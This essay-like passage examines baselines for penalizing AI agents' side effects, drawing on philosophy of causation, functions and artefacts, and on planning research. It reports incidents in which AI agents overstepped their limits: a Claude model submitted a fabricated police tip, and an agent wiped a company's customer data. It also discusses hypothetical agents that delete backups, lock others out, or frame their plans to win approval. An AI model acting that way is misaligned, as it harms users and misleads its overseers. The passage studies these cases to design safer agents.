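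Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, separated malfunction from rarity and wrongdoing. In their story, a vending machine has levers for pencils and a lever for erasers. The eraser lever often malfunctions and also releases a broken pencil. A professor who doesn't know this pulls the eraser lever, an assistant pulls a pencil lever, and a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. Participants rated the malfunction as likely and didn't think the professor had done anything morally wrong. They still tended to pick the faulty lever over the working one as the cause, but did not tend to pick the professor over the assistant. When both levers worked and the professor had broken a rule, they tended to pick the professor over the assistant but not one lever over the other.

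So people can treat something as malfunctioning even when they expect it to malfunction. This is a reason not to infer proper functioning from frequency alone. It is weaker evidence about bodies, because nobody chose a purpose for the liver as somebody did for the lever.

When norms conflict, someone has to decide which takes priority. Suppose the neighbour promised to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. Watering them is normal in the moral sense, but forgetting them is normal in the statistical sense. Halpern and Hitchcock allow two situations to be incomparable, meaning that neither is more normal and they are not equally normal. But they count something as a cause only if an alternative is at least as normal as what happened, which an incomparable alternative is not. So if nobody decides between the norms, the neighbour's broken promise no longer counts as a cause.

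The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether people could avoid moral responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. They guessed that people would blame the neighbour just as much, but see the neighbour as less of a cause and assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for relying on such a person. A penalty based only on what people predict would have a worse result for an AI agent, because an agent that everyone knew to be careless would receive no penalty for carelessness.

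*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticizes Halpern and Hitchcock for combining what usually happens and what should happen in a single normality ranking. It proposes using probabilities for the first and a separate set of norms for the second. This would suit a harm penalty, because people could then check whether an agent had done something unusual, something forbidden or both.

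We must also be able to apply the norms before we know what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule about who may take pens meets this condition, but "don't cause problems" does not, because we would have to know who caused a problem to tell who broke the rule. For the same reason, a designer can't define a side effect as a departure from normal conduct and then define normal conduct as conduct without side effects.

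### What people expect an agent to do

In an online exchange with Krakovna, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that the natural way to judge an agent's impact on a person is to compare what it did with what the person expected it to do. This often gives the same answer as the stepwise inaction baseline. We don't expect strangers to step on our feet or steal our wallets, so both baselines count these as impacts.

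The stepwise inaction baseline and a baseline of what you expected give different answers about how much other drivers affect you. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each driver with one who has just fallen into a coma. In that case there would be crashes everywhere and you would be stuck in a huge traffic jam, so by this baseline other drivers have an enormous impact on you simply by continuing to drive. If the baseline is what you expected, ordinary driving has almost no impact, but a driver who actually fell into a coma and crashed would have a large one.

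To compare this proposal with the earlier baselines, let E(s) be the state one step after s if the agent does what people expect. The baseline is then:

bₜ = E(sₜ₋₁)

This is the stepwise inaction baseline with expected action in place of inaction. It gives better answers in the cases of the open door and the red light. Suppose a broken vase or a dead pedestrian counts as 1, the measure counts only losses, and the forecasts assume that the agent does nothing after the step in question. If each failure counts once, the total penalties are:

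| What the agent does | Stepwise inaction | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| Goes out and leaves the door open | 1 | 1 |
| Goes out and closes the door | 1 | 0 |
| Drives off and runs the red light | 1 | 1 |
| Drives off and brakes at the light | 1 | 0 |

People expect an agent that is going to the store to open the door, so opening it carries no penalty. They then expect it to close the door, so leaving it open carries a penalty of 1. The baseline also penalizes putting the rescued vase back on the belt, because nobody expects that. Since the expectations come from people, who know what the task is for, this baseline can distinguish harmful from useful offsetting, which neither inaction baseline could do.

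The baseline has to be what would happen if the agent acted as people expected, not what people expected to happen overall. Suppose a visitor unexpectedly knocks over a vase. The first baseline doesn't penalize the agent, because the visitor would have knocked over the vase even if the agent had acted as expected. The second would penalize the agent and give it a reason to prevent surprises of every kind, which would again lead it to interfere.

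Krakovna replied that the right comparison on the road was the initial inaction baseline, in which the other drivers never leave their garages. Shah answered that it is unclear when this baseline should start for a human, who has no equivalent of the beginning of a training episode. The roads in this baseline would also always be empty, so you would always feel an impact from not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

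Krakovna's main objection was that Shah's baseline is a counterfactual too, because someone has to work out what would have happened if events had gone as expected. It also requires a lot of subjective information that is hard to elicit, and a person may not have a single expectation. For example, when somebody's behaviour surprises us, we often also think we should have seen it coming. Shah largely agreed, and added that there was no clear way to turn the proposal into code. He had meant it as an account of what people *call* impactful, and had no strong view on which baseline would prevent catastrophes.

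I(s) requires only a model of the world, whereas E(s) also requires a model of what people expect, and it works only if they expect the right things. The zeros in the table depend on people expecting drivers to brake at red lights. In a town where everyone expects drivers to run red lights, an agent that ran one would receive no penalty.

### Penalties for departing from human conduct

Instead of asking people what they expect, a designer can train a model to imitate what they do and penalize an agent for departing from it. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the imitation takes action a in some situation, and π(a) the probability that the agent takes it. A common penalty is:

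penalty = sum over all actions a of π(a) × log(π(a) ÷ π₀(a))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When developers train language models on human feedback, they often use it to keep the new model close to an earlier version that was trained largely on text people wrote.

Suppose human van drivers use a legal parking bay for 80 per cent of deliveries and block a cycle lane for the other 20 per cent. A self-driving van that copies these proportions receives no penalty. One that always uses the bay receives a penalty of 0.22, and one that always blocks the lane receives 1.61. The penalty favours the bay only because most drivers use it. On a highway, the van is compared with a person who is driving rather than with doing nothing, which would cause a crash. Calculating the penalty also doesn't require forecasting an action's consequences.

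But it also contains no information about how bad those consequences are. If people do something once in a thousand deliveries, an agent that always does it receives a penalty of 6.9, whether the action is singing to the customer or driving across a playground. If people do it once in a million, the penalty is 13.8, only twice as large. A large enough task reward would outweigh either penalty.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue against training AI systems to match observed human behaviour before deployment. They call this *forward empirical* alignment and count training on human feedback as a form of it. They prefer *prescriptive* alignment, in which people state principles in advance and train the system to follow them. They reason that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but rather bad at acting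 on them. They cite a study in which the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey.

Much of their case concerns sampling. The people researchers observe may differ from the people who matter, some will refuse to take part, and important influences on behaviour may go unrecorded. Collecting more data doesn't remove these biases. In the van example, if only drivers who agree to carry a camera supply data, they may park more carefully than other drivers. The sample would then describe typical driving poorly but provide a better baseline. Sampling bias is therefore less clearly a fault when the aim is to learn what people should do than when it is to learn what they do.

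Rodemann and colleagues also object that systems fitted to human behaviour will take on a human-centred view of the world and miss discoveries outside it. This objection seems stronger for an AI scientist than for a penalty on harm to people, which is meant to reflect human concerns. They still support using observation to explain and adjust a system after deployment, when people can more easily separate the adjustment from the original model.

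### Rules that developers write

Developers of language-model agents also state principles for how the agents should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes the goal of preventing them from causing serious harm to users or others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions are incomplete, an agent should fill in the details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

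To follow this rule, an agent has to distinguish details of the task from side effects. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to a conference. Choosing a seat is a detail, but cancelling the user's hotel to release a travel credit is a side effect, even if it makes the flight cheaper. The agent can tell the two apart by what the user expects, but not by comparing them with what would happen if it did nothing.

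A designer could also compare the agent's conduct with what the user intended. This baseline differs from what the user predicts, because a user can predict an agent's mistakes without intending them, and from what morality requires, because a user can intend something immoral. It would be closest to Gorr's preference baseline and would have a similar weakness, since people can want things at other people's expense. It would therefore need a separate rule, such as OpenAI's goal of preventing serious harm to others.

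### Common wrongs and new actions

Expectations also change as agents become common. Suppose every delivery van now drives itself, and blocking the cycle lane saves time worth 0.5 points per delivery. With β, the penalty's scale factor, set to 1, the best policy for an agent multiplies the odds of blocking the lane by about 1.65 relative to the baseline. If the designer relearns the baseline each year from the vans then on the road, the share of deliveries that block the lane changes as follows:

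| Years | Baseline relearned each year | Baseline kept from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 29% |
| 3 | 53% | 29% |
| 4 | 65% | 29% |
| 5 | 75% | 29% |

If the designer then relearns the baseline again, a van that always uses the legal bay will receive a penalty of 1.40, while one that always blocks the lane will receive only 0.28. The agents have made the wrong action normal, much as the harmful household product lowered the sliding limit for lungs. Keeping the original baseline prevents this but also penalizes vans for adapting to new loading areas that no human driver used.

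A moral baseline should be more stable, because cyclists have the same claim to the lane however many vans block it. But people's moral views can follow what is common. Halpern and Hitchcock mention that less than a hundred years ago, teachers often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, apparently because most people wrote that way. If people grow up with vans in the cycle lane, they may stop thinking it is wrong to block it. A designer who surveyed them about proper conduct would then get much the same answer as one who counted vans.

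A baseline that imitates people can also penalize helpful and harmful actions about equally when both are new. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's supplies discovers that a software fault will stop several infusion pumps within the hour. It could write and install a repair, which no supply manager has ever done. An accurate imitation of supply managers gives this a probability close to zero, so the penalty is very large, and it would be about as large if the agent erased the pumps' software. Comparing each action with inaction could distinguish them, because the pumps fail without the repair and keep working with it. An imitation learned from data may not even penalize new actions reliably, since it has to estimate probabilities for situations its data don't cover, and a bad estimate could make either action look ordinary.

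A large penalty for unfamiliar actions is still reasonable when there is time to consult someone, because people find it hardest to foresee the effects of things nobody has done before. The agent could wake the engineer on duty, explain the fault and propose the repair. If the engineer agreed, the repair would become the expected action and carry no penalty under Shah's baseline. But the agent would then have an incentive to describe its plans in whatever way was most likely to win approval, so the designer would have to compare its actions with what the engineer would have expected after an accurate description.

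## Side effects on things that are not organisms

On July 18, 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

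The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The tip did not impair anyone's organs, so both versions of the normal-function baseline give a penalty of zero. The website also worked normally, since it accepted the text, stored it and filtered it out. An initial inaction baseline would count the tip as one extra record in the database, but it would count a real witness's tip the same way.

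According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid the model from submitting forms. Enough false tips could do damage, even though a single one isn't destructive in the way that deleting a file is. Suppose detectives can check 25 tips a week and receive 20 real ones. Five false tips would take up only their spare time, but each additional one would displace a real tip. To count this as damage, a designer needs some idea of what a tip line is supposed to do.

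### What people make things for

Vases, databases and tip lines don't belong to a species, but they are *artefacts*, things that people make or use for a purpose. Artiga points out in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that an artefact's function sets a standard, as a biological function does. A computer's fan is supposed to cool the computer and malfunctions if it doesn't. The fan's hum is not part of its function, just as a heart's thumping is not part of the heart's function.

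Philosophers disagree about where these functions come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artefacts arranges the theories by how much they rely on people's intentions. According to Karen Neander, a thing has a function if a designer selects it for an effect the designer believes or hopes it will have. Users can also give things functions this way, so someone who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel that function at once. Ruth Millikan relies mainly on history. In her theory, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that led people to keep making them. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start from the designer's plan for using the thing, but also require good reason to think the plan will work.

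An agent may have to choose between these theories. Suppose engineers built a log file to help them find bugs, and the accounts department later began using it to bill customers. The engineers fix the last bug, and an agent deletes the file. If the designers' intentions determine the file's function, it no longer had one, but if users can give it a new function, the agent has destroyed part of the billing system. Such cases are common because people often find new uses for things. The encyclopedia mentions plates, which people make to hold food but also put under potted plants.

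Asking designers and users what a thing is for would still miss some functions. Artiga's example is a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity, although nobody in the group intends it to. Artiga therefore combines the two approaches. A clear case of an artefact function meets two conditions. People have kept making things of that kind partly because of the effect, and someone designs, makes or uses this particular thing for that effect. The log file's use in billing meets only the second condition. A designer using this theory would have to decide how much protection less clear cases deserve.

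Setting the lower limit of normal is another problem. For lungs, the limit came from the distribution of scores in a population, but a company's customer database may be the only one of its kind. A unique thing can still have a function, as the first zip had the function of joining two edges of cloth, but its lower limit has to come from a specification, a contract or somebody's stated needs.

The claim that this baseline needs no value judgement is partly right, because one can report what a designer intended without approving of it. But a computer virus that steals passwords also has a function, and an agent that deletes the virus stops it from working, so somebody has to decide whose purposes the penalty should protect. Even when an object's purpose deserves protection, the object may matter for other reasons too. If a robot breaks a vase that the owner's grandmother made and replaces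 it with a plastic one, the new vase may hold just as many flowers, but the owner has still lost something their grandmother made.

The idea of normal functioning fits a bank balance least well. John Searle holds that money has its functions because people collectively accept it as money. Suppose an agent moves $900 of the $1,000 in a customer's account to a stranger's account. Nothing has malfunctioned, since people still accept all $1,000 as money and both accounts still work, but the customer can no longer pay the rent.

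### What a part does for the whole

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defined the function of a part as what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. This definition does not refer to a designer or a history. To explain how a web shop takes orders, for example, an engineer divides that capacity into simpler ones. The function of one program is to display the goods, that of another is to check the customer's card, and that of a database is to store the order.

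Once someone has chosen a capacity to explain, which parts contribute to it is a matter of fact. But a shop has many capacities, including some its owner doesn't want. A security hole contributes to the shop's capacity to leak card numbers, so the hole has a function relative to that capacity, and an agent that repairs it removes a working part. The designer of a side-effect penalty would choose the capacity to take orders and ignore the capacity to leak card numbers, but that choice depends on what people want from the shop.

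Artiga also repeats the objection that this account leaves no room for malfunction. Only something with a function can malfunction, and a part that has stopped contributing to the system no longer has one. If an agent wiped the order database, the database would have no function, so it would not count as faulty. The causal version of the normal-function baseline supplies the standard this account lacks by comparing what the database contributes now with what it would have contributed if the agent had done nothing.

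### Whether an ecosystem has a normal state

The parts of an ecosystem also depend on one another, but nobody designed most ecosystems. A lake doesn't have a selected-effect function either, because lakes don't leave offspring that inherit their features, as the fish in them do. Other lakes could provide a reference class, but they differ in depth, climate and soil, so someone would have to decide which are similar enough to include.

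A lake's own past might supply a normal state instead, but ecosystems also change when nobody damages them. An abandoned field can turn into scrub and then into woodland, and some pine forests need occasional fires to open their cones. A shallow lake can be clear and full of plants or cloudy with algae, and either condition can sustain itself for years. Suppose an AI system manages the fertilizer on a farm, and the run-off turns a clear lake cloudy. The lake is abnormal compared with the last fifty years, but if it was cloudy for the two centuries before that, it could count as normal over the longer period. The same problem arose in choosing which years' lung scores to pool.

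System function applies more easily, but again only after someone has chosen a capacity. A marsh can hold back floods, feed ducks and breed mosquitoes that carry malaria, and draining it ends all three. Ecologists can measure each loss without deciding whether the marsh is worse off. Measuring *resilience*, the ability to recover from a disturbance, doesn't avoid the choice, because a cloudy lake can also be very resilient, which makes it hard to clear.

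The claim that normal functioning can be identified without a value judgement therefore seems weaker for ecosystems than for organs or artefacts. Nearly everyone would say that a lake covered in dead fish is in bad condition, probably because of what they want from lakes and how they feel about fish. The initial inaction baseline requires only an estimate of whether this lake would have stayed clear without the fertilizer, and no account of what is normal for lakes. It leaves open whether cloudy water is a harm.

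### Deleting the backups

It is easier to say how resilient a computer system should be, because the people who run it usually know what they would want to recover. They also notice quickly when an agent destroys data they use every day. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes PocketOS, whose founder said in April 2026 that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds.

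Lost backups can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose a web shop keeps a copy of its data from each of the last 30 nights. The disk is nearly full, so the owner asks an agent to free some space, and the agent deletes the 29 oldest copies. The website is as fast as before and orders keep arriving. Twelve days later, the accountant discovers that a software fault has been altering invoices since ten days before the deletion. The one copy the agent kept already contains altered invoices. If the agent had left the disk alone, the shop would still have several copies from before the fault.

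If the baseline measures *current function*, the penalty at the time of the deletion is zero, because every service works as well as it would have without the deletion. A difference appears only twelve days later, when the staff try to restore the invoices and can't. If such a fault occurs in one month out of fifty, an agent that trains in simulated months will receive no penalty for deleting the backups 49 times out of 50. An agent that could forecast rare faults would do better, but it would then be measuring more than current function.

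*Reserve capacity* is what a system could do if something went wrong. Biostatistical theory already allows for it, since Boorse requires organs to be ready for typical demands. For the shop, we can measure reserve capacity by the number of nightly copies it could restore. If the owner's policy requires at least seven, then seven is the lower limit, and the causal version gives:

penalty = max(0, min(7, 30) − 1) = 6

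This detects the loss immediately, but the owner sets the limit. Typical practice would be a poor substitute for the owner's limit, because most shops might keep too few backups.

With the *initial inaction* baseline, the comparison world still contains all 30 copies, so the agent can be penalized immediately for losing 29 of them. Nobody has to state what the backups are for or how many are enough. But the agent is also penalized for deleting copies that the shop doesn't need or that a privacy law requires the shop to delete. And if the disk would otherwise have filled up and stopped the shop from taking orders, a measure that counts gains as well as losses would penalize the agent for keeping the shop open.

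None of these penalties directly represents the difference between a backup and an ordinary old file. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Amie Thomasson points out that kinds of artefact come with norms about how to treat them, as well as functions. People use both sponges and paper towels to wipe up spills, but they normally wash the sponge and throw the towel away. Similarly, people expect to delete temporary files and keep backups, even though the shop's programs may not be using either. An agent would have to learn these norms from people, since it could not work them out from how well the shop is running.

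### What other people and agents can still do

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) measures side effects by what others can still achieve after an agent has acted, while attainable utility and relative reachability usually measure the acting agent's own abilities. In the paper's example, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't.

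Their method starts with a list of goals that particular agents might pursue later, each with a weight. Every goal on the list must be achievable for its agent at the start. The acting agent then looks for a plan that completes its own task with the lowest score:

score = sum of the weights of all listed goals that their agents can no longer achieve

The weights can represent how likely or how important each goal is. Klassen and colleagues also score plans more strictly, by whether others can still reach their goals by the routes they intended.

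In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil onto every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. But it can clean up to three squares, and if it chooses the right route and the right squares to clean, it blocks only one goal. The raccoon then reaches the fountain by a different path than it had planned.

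In the tests, protecting goals directly worked better than minimizing the number of changes, but planning took longer. Minimizing changes reduced the truck's side effects from 17 changed facts to 13 but still left all three goals blocked. In a problem about painting floor tiles, it cut the changes from 6 to 2, but the new plan blocked another agent's goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Protecting goals directly increased the truck's planning time from half a second to 38 seconds.

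To apply the method to the web shop, suppose the list contains three goals of equal weight. A customer wants to place an order, an engineer wants to restore last night's data, and the accountant wants to see the invoices from twenty nights ago. Take the initial inaction penalty as the number of files that the agent itself could never restore or rebuild. Just after a nightly backup, the four measures would give:

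| What the agent does | Current function: do services stop? | Reserve capacity: copies below the limit | Initial inaction: files lost for good | Others' goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes temporary files that programs can rebuild | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the 10 oldest backups | no | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Deletes the 29 oldest backups | no | 6 | 29 | 1 |
| Deletes the live database | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
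| Moves all the backups to a store that only the agent can open | no | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last row is the same kind of case as the high shelf. Every backup is intact and would work if someone could open it, so measures of function and of the agent's own abilities both miss the loss. Counting the goals people can still achieve would detect it, and would also detect the theft of the $900 if paying the rent were on the list. It would not detect the false tip, because the spam filter left the detectives able to do everything they could do before.

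Measures of function can detect some losses that goal-based measures miss. If an agent makes the website ten times slower, customers can still place orders, so the goal-based score doesn't change. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a variant could also count how much harder a goal has become to achieve. Another limitation is that they consider only what others can do immediately after the agent finishes. If the agent wears out a backup disk enough that it will fail next month, the engineer can still restore last night's data today. A technician who compared the disk's error rate with the manufacturer's specification would find the damage straight away.

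Klassen and colleagues use the starting state as their baseline. This is harmless in their setting because nothing else changes while the agent acts. In a busy shop, that baseline would again give the agent a reason to interfere, so the designer would need to compare what others can do now with what they could have done if the agent had stayed idle.

Choosing which goals to list also involves values. A robot that locks the shop at night blocks a burglar's goal, and most designers would leave that goal off the list or give it no weight. Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent protecting the listed goals could cause more disruption to unlisted ones. The accountant's goal protects the old backups only if someone thought to list it before the agent started deleting files.
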